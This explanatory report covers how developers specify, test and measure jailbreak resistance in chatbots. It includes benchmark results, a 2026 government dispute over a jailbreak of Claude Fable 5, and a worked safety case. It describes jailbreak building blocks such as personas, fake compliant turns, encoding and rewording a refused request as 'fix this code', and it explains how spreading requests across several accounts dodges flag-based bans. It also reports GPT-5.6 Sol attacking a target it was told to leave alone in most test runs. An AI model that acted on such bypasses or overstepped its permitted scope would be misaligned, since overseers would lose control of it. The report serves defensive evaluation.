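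| Cost | Expert red-teamers need at least 300 hours, on average, to find a jailbreak that achieves this. |
| Detection | Monitors flag at least half of the harmful answers that reach a user, each within a minute. |
| Response | Software suspends an account at its second flag, and a person reviews the case within four hours. The developer blocks any confirmed jailbreak within seven days. |
| False alarms | The safeguards block at most 0.1% of ordinary exchanges. |
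| Residual risk | The chance that such attackers succeed is at most 1% a year. The developer expects jailbreaks that answer fewer than ten questions, and repairs them without withdrawing the service. |
| Withdrawal | If a jailbreak that answers ten or more questions is in circulation and has no fix within 24 hours, the developer turns off advanced biology for unverified users. |

The limit on false alarms rules out a chatbot that refuses everything. The attacker line also limits what the developer promises, since this specification does not cover a state weapons programme.

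Three people working full time for six months have about 3,000 hours, ten times what the experts need, so the effort requirement protects against them only if they are much slower than the experts. If they are not, the defence must rely on detection.

If each harmful answer has an independent 50% chance of being flagged, an attacker using one account gets all ten answers only 2% of the time, because the first nine must produce at most one flag. Even that figure is optimistic, since flags are unlikely to be independent and a wording that gets past the monitor once will probably do so again. An attacker with five accounts can get all ten answers by asking two questions on each, because no account is suspended before its second answer arrives. The specification therefore also needs to require the developer to count flags together across accounts that share a payment method, device or identity.

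### The five steps of the AISI principles

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises a five-step process that the institute proposed in 2025 for developers to check their defences against misuse.

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, preferably with the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions. In the example, these are the attacker and harm lines and the limits that follow them.
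2. It lists its safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusal training and monitors, stop someone with access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep attackers out. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working, for instance by finding and blocking new jailbreaks.
3. It gathers evidence that the safeguards are good enough, from red-teaming, fixed sets of test prompts or automated attacks. AISI wants outsiders either to produce some of this evidence or to assess the developer's own.
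4. It plans regular reassessments, because a defence that was adequate at launch may fail against later jailbreaks.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. AISI recommends showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version, with redactions if necessary.

The third step is much easier to carry out if the first is precise. A red team can try to answer 10 of 20 questions within 300 hours, and everyone can agree on whether it succeeded. AISI's example of a requirement is less precise. It turns a company rule against malicious cyberattacks into the requirement that safeguards "must prevent users from being able to use the model to perform" them. Read literally, this is another version of "cannot be jailbroken", and it can be tested only if it includes the details about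 attackers that AISI calls a valuable addition.

The process also lets the developer decide how strict the requirements are, so a company could follow all five steps carefully and prove that it meets a very low standard. AISI later published *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, an example of a full safety case built on such evaluations, which is relevant to deciding when the remaining risk is low enough.

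### Three ways to set the bar

A developer can decide how strong a defence must be by choosing which attackers it should stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, applies this approach to weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000. SL3 is meant to stop groups such as criminal syndicates, with about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. SL5 is meant to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations, with about 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion.

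Developers have adopted the levels for their original purpose. For example, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly SL2 security for a model that reaches the framework's first warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction.

The attacker classes are also useful for misuse, but most of the security measures aren't, because a user who jailbreaks a chatbot doesn't need to steal anything. The attackers' budgets help to test a plan. If a fresh identity costs $50, as in the earlier example about replacing accounts, an attacker with $1 million can buy 20,000 of them. The classes are less stable for misuse, though, because jailbreaks are so easy to copy that a defence specified against amateurs may have to withstand jailbreaks written by professionals.

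A second way is to list the attacks a system must resist. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, published such a list as its Minimal Standard, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Under the standard, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets usable help.

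The list has 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example as missing text in a made-up technical manual that the model has to complete. Another 21 strengthen the attack, for example by giving the model a persona or inventing earlier turns in which it complied. Another 17 disguise the content, such as by encoding it, and the last six are follow-up messages. Attackers usually combine several blocks. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so testers have to sample them. In the tests of July 2026, a jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in a domain. Two of the four flagship models failed.

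Timm and colleagues call the standard a minimum because other companies already use publicly described defences that would meet it. A developer that fails has little excuse, and an outsider can check whether it fails without access to the company's records. Passing gives less assurance, because version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. A model could pass and still be vulnerable to the automated attack that AISI used to beat two leading classifiers. A fixed list of attacks also becomes outdated, and a developer can train a model on it. The standard is better used as a minimum, as FAR.AI presents it, than as a full specification.

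The third way is to base the required safeguards on the harm a model could cause. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the higher "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

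This approach puts the most effort where an attack would do the most damage, but "sufficiently" leaves much to the company's judgement. Two developers could agree that their models are dangerous and still disagree about whether 30 or 3,000 hours of resistance is enough. The approaches work best together. The risk level determines how much protection a model needs, the attacker class defines whom it must withstand, and testing against a list of known attacks catches careless failures with little effort.

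### What the rules ask for

Official rules are more specific about what a company must do after an incident than about how well its defence must resist attack. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should have safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, and should monitor the models after release.

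The code gives a developer two days to make an initial report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, or might have been. The deadlines do not limit how long detection takes, and a jailbreak that has harmed nobody would not normally trigger them.

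EN 304 223, a baseline standard for AI security from the European standards body ETSI, requires operators to log what users and the system do. It also requires developers and operators to prepare and test plans for handling incidents and recovering from them, but lets each organisation decide how fast its response and recovery must be.

NIST's preliminary Cyber AI Profile (December 2025) is voluntary guidance that applies the institute's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The framework's main functions include detection, response and recovery, so it suits this kind of defence well. But a company could follow the guidance without deciding how many hours a jailbreak should take to find.

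The US government has also sought access to models before release. A June 2026 executive order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for developers to give the government access up to 30 days ahead. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, criticises how little the public knows about it. Early access gives officials time to test a defence, but they also need a standard to test it against, and the lack of one contributed to a confrontation ten days after the order.

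### The June 2026 dispute

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Amazon researchers bypassed those safeguards within days, and on June 12 the government imposed export controls on both versions.

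Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, gave the clearest account of the method. Anthropic showed her the report on the jailbreak, and she said Anthropic wasn't paying her. In passages quoted by Willison (2026), she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris thinks this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass.

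Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company's first statement, on the day of the order, described only the discovery of minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding on June 11. The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any other country or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This covered foreigners in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company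 couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it turned off both models for everyone that evening.

The government said it feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also cites an official who told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos.

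This argument has some merit. If a small change of wording gets past a refusal, officials can reasonably ask what else it would unlock. With a model this capable, the answer could matter a great deal, but they could not have found it in 90 minutes. Semafor also reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access with the company.

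The jailbreak was probably not the only cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out, after Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos than the government had approved.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, and perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer. Anthropic had designed the defence to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to detect and stop those that worked. It had required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate. It argued that requiring every developer to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially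 halt all new model deployments".

That is a reasonable detect-and-escalate design. But the statement gave no figure for "very expensive" and no deadline for detecting or stopping an attack, so officials had little to hold the company to. The government's position was no more precise. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI also questioned the legal basis, saying the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

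Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. These are the company's own results, but they are the most relevant evidence on how much the jailbreak helped an attacker, and they support its view that this finding was minor. They don't show how far a better attacker could have taken the method.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests from programmers doing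 routine coding.

Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick said the company had also agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that he kept the right to reimpose a licence "should circumstances change". The government therefore accepted a repair and a set of commitments, although it had reportedly wanted a jailbreak-proof model, which still didn't exist.

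### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It classed the Amazon finding as minor because, by its account, the jailbreak got into this margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities behind it.

In July, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should and should not stop. They should block ransomware, for example, and exploit development, even though legitimate security testers need it. They should allow debugging and the repair of simple or already identified vulnerabilities. This list is the "named harm" part of a specification, and it would have been more useful if published before the dispute.

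Anthropic also drafted a severity scale with its partners, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where each level is several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

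A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's tests on the eight other models are right, the Amazon finding would probably be CJS-0. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if no fix is available soon, but they can't lower it.

The comparison with existing tools makes the score change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero. This makes sense for a single jailbreak, because an attacker could use a scanner instead. But if every developer compares its model with everyone else's, a dangerous ability can become acceptable because several companies have failed to protect it. A specification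 with a fixed harm, like the ten questions in the biology example, doesn't change in this way.

The draft is also more specific about severity than about response times. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic says it will start deploying mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It proposes no time limit for confirming the severity or finishing the repair.

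## How is partial protection measured?

A requirement such as "experts need at least 300 hours to find a jailbreak" is useful only if somebody can test it. Testers have several measures, and the same test can look reassuring or alarming depending on which one they report. Suppose a red team spends 400 hours attacking a chatbot and sends it 20,000 harmful requests at five cents each. The team gets 200 harmful answers and finds two universal jailbreaks, the first after 150 hours.

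| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 1% |
| Success within 100 attempts | 63%, if attempts are independent |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.1 |
| Time to the first universal jailbreak | 150 hours |
| Cost per universal jailbreak | $500 in model fees, or $20,500 if the testers earn $100 an hour |

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. It compares two defences fairly if both face the same attacks, but a tester can change it by choosing different attacks. If half of 100 strong attacks succeed, adding 900 weak ones that all fail lowers the rate from 50% to 5% without any change in the defence.

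In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that the success rate doesn't measure whether an attack works again on the next run or whether it works on other models. Two attacks with similar rates may also exploit different weaknesses and need different fixes. When the researchers compared 13 attacks and five defences on a wider set of measures, the results often contradicted conclusions drawn from the success rate alone.

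A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. This removes the reward for refusing everything, but a buyer can't tell from a middling score alone whether a model is too lax or too cautious.

Models are best compared by how much effort an attacker needs to break them, not just by whether testers can break them at all. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that his team has broken every leading model it tested, but that developers' work on safeguards has made this much harder.

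### The attempt budget

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt independently has probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A defence that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail at least once against an attacker who makes 100 of them. If each attempt becomes ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker can restore roughly the same odds by making ten times as many.

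OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against automated attackers that read the model's answers and adjusted their approach over several turns. The test set a budget of n attempts, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training, and it found that Astra did better against them than earlier models did. It ran the test without the classifiers and other safeguards in its products, so the result covers only the model itself, which is one layer of the defence.

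Running all n attempts is better than calculating the result from a single-attempt rate, because real attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance of getting through, or that one request in 100 always gets through and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed request is useless. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts.

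Attackers also differ in skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from the company's tests and public competitions, reports in one set of results that 4,508 red-teamers made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 2.8% of the time. If every attempt had that chance, someone who made 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, and the average participant made more than 1,200. But only 26% of participants ever succeeded, averaging 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages. Even so, 2.8% is not the success rate of either the typical participant, who never broke a model, or the experts.

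### Queries and hours

Anthropic's bounty programme for its classifiers reported vulnerabilities per thousand queries. This measure counts distinct techniques, so a tester who gets 500 answers with one jailbreak adds one to the total. But queries are a poor measure of effort because software can send so many. The automated attack in AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* needed over 600,000 queries, or about 0.0017 vulnerabilities per thousand. That is a third of the rate Anthropic found for its production system, so a defence could score well on this measure and still be broken by an attack costing a few hundred dollars.

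Measured rates also depend on what counts as a vulnerability. Gray Swan counts individual successes, while Anthropic counted only techniques that worked on most of its questions. Gray Swan's 2.8%, or 28 successes per thousand messages, is thousands of times Anthropic's rate, but this ratio is meaningless as a comparison of the defences because the two rates count different things.

The number of hours attackers take to find a first universal jailbreak is the closest equivalent to a safe's rating in minutes. It measures human effort, which is often the scarce resource, but a single discovery is very weak evidence about the average time needed. For example, participants spent 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's production system and found one vulnerability, which was not universal. If they were equally likely to find one in any hour, the 95% confidence interval for the average time to find one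 is about 310 to 69,000 hours.

An average time to discovery also doesn't guarantee a minimum. If discoveries occur at random and take 300 hours on average, one team in ten will succeed within the first 32 hours. The measurement stops at the first discovery, so it doesn't include the time others need to copy it.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates the cost of jailbreaking a model. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four flagship models with attacks that combined building blocks from the Minimal Standard. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

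Testing every combination on all 360 harmful requests in the dataset would have been too expensive, so the team tested them in three stages. Each combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber. Those that passed had to work on at least 12 of 24 new requests. The team then tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the area and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54.

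| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if any exist |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if any exist |

Against Grok, 77% of the expert's choices were universal in at least one area, compared with 6.3% of the random combinations. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The random search still found the same weak areas as the expert, so a developer can use it as a low-effort way to decide where to look more closely.

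Progress between versions was uneven. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

The $58 and $278 figures are the team's spending on each model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who stops after finding one jailbreak. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and confirms the remaining combinations on about 100 requests. The estimate also allows for near-duplicates, because an attacker is less likely to stumble on one of ten versions of the same trick than on one of ten different tricks.

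By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Prices depend heavily on the method used. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for Grok's cyber safeguards, while the second method gives $206. Timm and colleagues found that changing their assumptions changed the prices but never the order of the models, so the ranking is more reliable than any dollar figure.

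The count of jailbreaks also depends on the graders. Three automated graders judged whether each answer complied, was relevant and contained enough harmful detail. When checked against human judgements of 600 answers, they wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. With that many successes missed, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76% on average, barely above the 75% needed to count as universal.

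In biology the graders missed a third of successes, so if the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% and not count as universal. They probably weren't spread evenly, since the graders did find those ten universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3. Still, the random search found none in biology for any of the four models, and that is weaker evidence than it looks. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted, but they don't think this affects the comparison between models.

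FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as developers release new models. The July results predate GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Gray Swan has tested some newer models on requests for help with biological weapons, and estimates that a single attempt to get a harmful answer succeeds 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. These figures can't be added to FAR.AI's table, because a model can give a harmful answer in 2.9% of attempts without having a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works on most requests.

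### What finding nothing proves

Suppose a share p of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random combinations include none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% if p is above about 0.3%. Finding none therefore puts p below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call the general approximation the rule of three: after n trials without a success, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n.

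The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks in the pool. They also provide no limit for attacks outside it. The 500 expert-guided combinations are useful evidence, but one person chose them, so applying the rule to them wouldn't give a limit for the whole pool.

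Timm and colleagues use the rule to calculate a minimum cost. If at most 0.3% of combinations work, an attacker who picks them at random has to try at least 333 on average. They multiply this by the cost of testing each combination and get a minimum of $14,200. That implies about $43 per combination, or 41 cents for each of the 103 requests in a full confirmation test.

The report describes this as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. That figure is a minimum for the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If the average were exactly $14,200, one attacker in ten would succeed for about $1,500 or less.

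The minimum may also overstate the cost for an attacker who drops bad combinations early. Dropping them after eight requests, instead of sending 103 requests to each combination, made Grok and Gemini five to 11 times cheaper to break. Yet the report gives the same $14,200 minimum for both approaches.

The minimum also cannot be used to compare defences. It is the same for Fable, Sol and the biology safeguards of Grok and Gemini, because random search found no universal jailbreak for any of them. If FAR.AI ran 2,000 random combinations and again found none, the minimum would double even though the models had not changed.

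OpenAI gave models very hard hacking challenges and planted an easier target in the surrounding test system, which the models were supposed to leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI similarly cautions that the test involved only two planted services, so it is limited evidence about how Astra would behave in other tasks.

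### What these tests leave out

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because searching against a live model takes substantial resources, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest defences. McKenzie and colleagues' attack on a layered defence shows how much this omission can matter. NIST recommends red-teaming competitions to help fill the gap, because human attackers adapt their methods to the model they are attacking.

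The dollar figures cover only the fees for using the model, not the cost of replacing banned accounts, which could be much larger. They also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. On Grok, 63 in 1,000 combinations worked, so an attacker would need about 16 tries to find one. At eight requests per try, plus the rest of a confirmation test, the attacker would send more than 200 openly harmful requests.

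If the developer flags half of these and bans an account after five flags, the attacker needs more than 20 accounts. At $50 per new identity, that adds over $1,000 to a jailbreak that FAR.AI prices at $58. Conversely, a defence with a high price per jailbreak may have no working system of bans.

Repair time is missing too. A jailbreak that costs $300 to find and works for a day may do less harm than one that costs $3,000 and works for six months.

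A harmful-looking answer may be wrong or useless. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or would give an attacker real help. They built the graders' checklists from harmful details in another jailbroken model's answers, so an answer could score well by repeating that model's mistakes. Earlier attacks on Claude Opus 4 made it noticeably less capable, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research finding that this loss disappears as models improve, so it would be unwise to count on jailbroken answers being bad.

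Measuring how much a jailbreak helps an attacker requires comparing what the attacker can do with the model and without it. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a lower score when a jailbreak produces many outputs but only some work, because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out the usable ones. The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed its own system, which rates jailbreaks by what they let people do, their scope and how easy they are to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

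### Drills and planted attacks

Testing detection and response requires an attack that staff don't know is a test. Testers could open ordinary accounts and send known jailbreaks to a version of the model that returns harmless placeholder text whenever a request gets past the safeguards. The accounts must be subject to bans like any others, or the test will measure only the barrier. AISI's test accounts were exempt from bans when it tested one of the classifiers it beat.

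The testers then record when each step happens. Suppose a jailbreak first works at 2:00 p.m., a monitor flags it at 2:02, a reviewer opens the case at 2:40 and the developer suspends the account at 2:55. The exposure time in Schwartau's rule is 55 minutes, long enough for an attacker who gets a harmful answer every five minutes to collect about 11. Reducing the wait for a reviewer could shorten the exposure by up to 38 minutes, while a faster monitor could shorten it by two at most.

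Averages can hide the worst cases. If nine drills take ten minutes each and a tenth, on a Sunday night, takes ten hours, the average is 69 minutes, which is not close to any of the actual times. An attacker can choose to act on a Sunday night, so the developer should report the slowest responses and run drills at weekends and near the end of shifts.

The rule of three applies to drills as well. If staff stop all 20 planted attacks in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. After 60 successes in a row, the limit is about 5% for attacks like the ones planted. Planting too many attacks would spoil the test, because reviewers who see attacks often may get better at spotting them than they would in normal work. Some test accounts should belong to testers posing as legitimate users with alarming questions, such as a toxicology lecturer, to measure how often staff ban people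 wrongly.

Earlier examples of companies testing parts of this process include Microsoft's simulated break-ins, the wrong verdicts that Bono planted for email analysts, and OpenAI's tests of its monitors on models told to misbehave. None of these exercises timed an attack on a chatbot from the first harmful answer to the ban and the repair.

Companies also publish response times that a drill could check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes its safeguards from training to release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), reports that the company has a mechanism to stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's targets allow 30 minutes to page staff and another 30 to investigate before anyone gives that order, so the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total. A drill on a Sunday night would test how long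 the paging and investigation take.

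## When is the remaining risk low enough?

Even if experts need 300 hours to break a chatbot, the decision to release it also depends on how many people would try to misuse it, how long they would persist and how much damage they could do. A safety case combines these factors in a structured argument that the system's risk is below a stated level, with evidence for each claim. Aerospace, nuclear and car companies have long written safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) argues that AI developers should borrow more of those industries' methods.

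*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds on AISI's five-step process and presents a complete safety argument for an imaginary developer. Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant could help a novice (someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend) cause large-scale harm, so the developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

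### From the top claim to the evidence

The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a threshold T of expected harm. T might be a number of deaths a year or a sum of money. "Expected" means averaged over possible outcomes, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths counts as ten deaths. The developer sets T by putting a number on a risk level that its safety policy describes in words.

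Three claims support the top-level claim: the assistant adds serious risk through only one route, the risk from that route stays below T while the safeguards work, and the safeguards will stay in place. The second needs the most support, so Clymer and colleagues divide it into smaller, checkable claims.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one route to harm | Experts' assessment of tests of its dangerous abilities |
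| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month of noticing the danger | The developer's written policy |
| The requests in the red-team test resemble those of real attackers | Expert judgement |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones | A comparison of the two |
| Red-teamers are more capable than novices, and have the resources and incentives to succeed | Hiring for skill, large payments for success, no shares in the company |
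| The model behaves in the test as it will in use | Arguments that it has no plausible reason to fake its behaviour and couldn't do so reliably |
| The estimate of time lost to bans is cautious | A separate test, which experts adjust |
| The risk estimate is cautious, even for the month after a total failure of the safeguards | Expert judgement of the assumptions and inputs |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The written policy, and the lack of outsiders likely to remove them |

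This layout lets a critic dispute one row without disputing the whole conclusion. It also shows how much of the evidence is expert judgement and promises. A written policy is good evidence that a developer intends to act within a month, but a record of drills would be better evidence that it can. Clymer and colleagues recommend such drills in a footnote.

An argument that depends on many claims can be weak even when each claim is likely to be true. If nine independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all nine are true is only 63%. One false claim doesn't necessarily push the risk above T, because caution elsewhere in the argument may leave enough margin, but the developer has to show that the margin is enough.

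### How red-team results become a curve

Experts write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of the route to harm. They keep these from the team that builds the safeguards, so that nobody can tune the safeguards to the test. The red team then tries to get the protected model to answer them, and graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's).

The rules favour the red-teamers. They can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs answers in a particular order. Red-teamers can also use other AI models and have a budget for buying jailbreaks on the black market. Contractors get a wage plus a bonus for success, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. The bounty programme pays outside participants only for results.

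The main test doesn't use bans, because banned red-teamers would spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. Red-teamers get a notice when they would have lost an account, and each notice adds time to their score. To measure how much time to add, a second red team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts adjust the result for methods that the team can't legally use.

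Suppose the second team finds that replacing an account takes eight hours. One red-teamer's results might then look like this:

| Hours spent on jailbreaks | Bans so far | Hours including bans | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | 90 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 | 108 | 15 |

The last two columns are points on a curve relating time spent to requests fulfilled. This red-teamer found a universal jailbreak after about 90 hours, and the next 12 answers took 18 hours. If each request had needed its own jailbreak, progress would have stayed slow. The time to the first universal jailbreak alone doesn't show how much help an attacker can get before or after finding it. The developer combines all the red-teamers' curves into a range of likely times for any number of requests, and extends that range beyond the length of the test.

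The test must also account for repairs. The hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next update, but the experts in the example judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. The test therefore runs an update after three successes or 24 hours, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are rare, the developer can give several variations of each one to different red-teamers to get more evidence of how well the updates work.

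### The uplift model

The curve gives the effort an attacker needs, and the uplift model converts this into risk. In words, the risk is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the chance of success averaged over how long attackers persist. In symbols,

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who persists for time t, and f(t) describes how common each length of attempt is. Only attempts that last more than two weeks count.

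The developer calculates R without the assistant, using p_none(t), and again with the protected assistant, using p_post(t). The difference is the uplift, which is the risk the assistant adds:

U = R_post − R_none

Experts estimate p_none directly. They also use tests of the model's abilities to estimate p_pre, the chance of success with an unprotected assistant. The safeguards then shift this curve later in time:

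p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice would make per day with the unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards to get r answers. Suppose a novice would make 90 requests in 30 days without safeguards, and evading the safeguards adds 60 days. The novice's chance of success after 90 days is then what it would have been after 30 days without them.

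### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year. Sixty last one month, 30 last three months and ten last a year. The safeguards delay every attacker by two months. These numbers are invented.

| Length of attempt | Attempts | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
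| 12 months | 10 | 1% | 5% | 4% |
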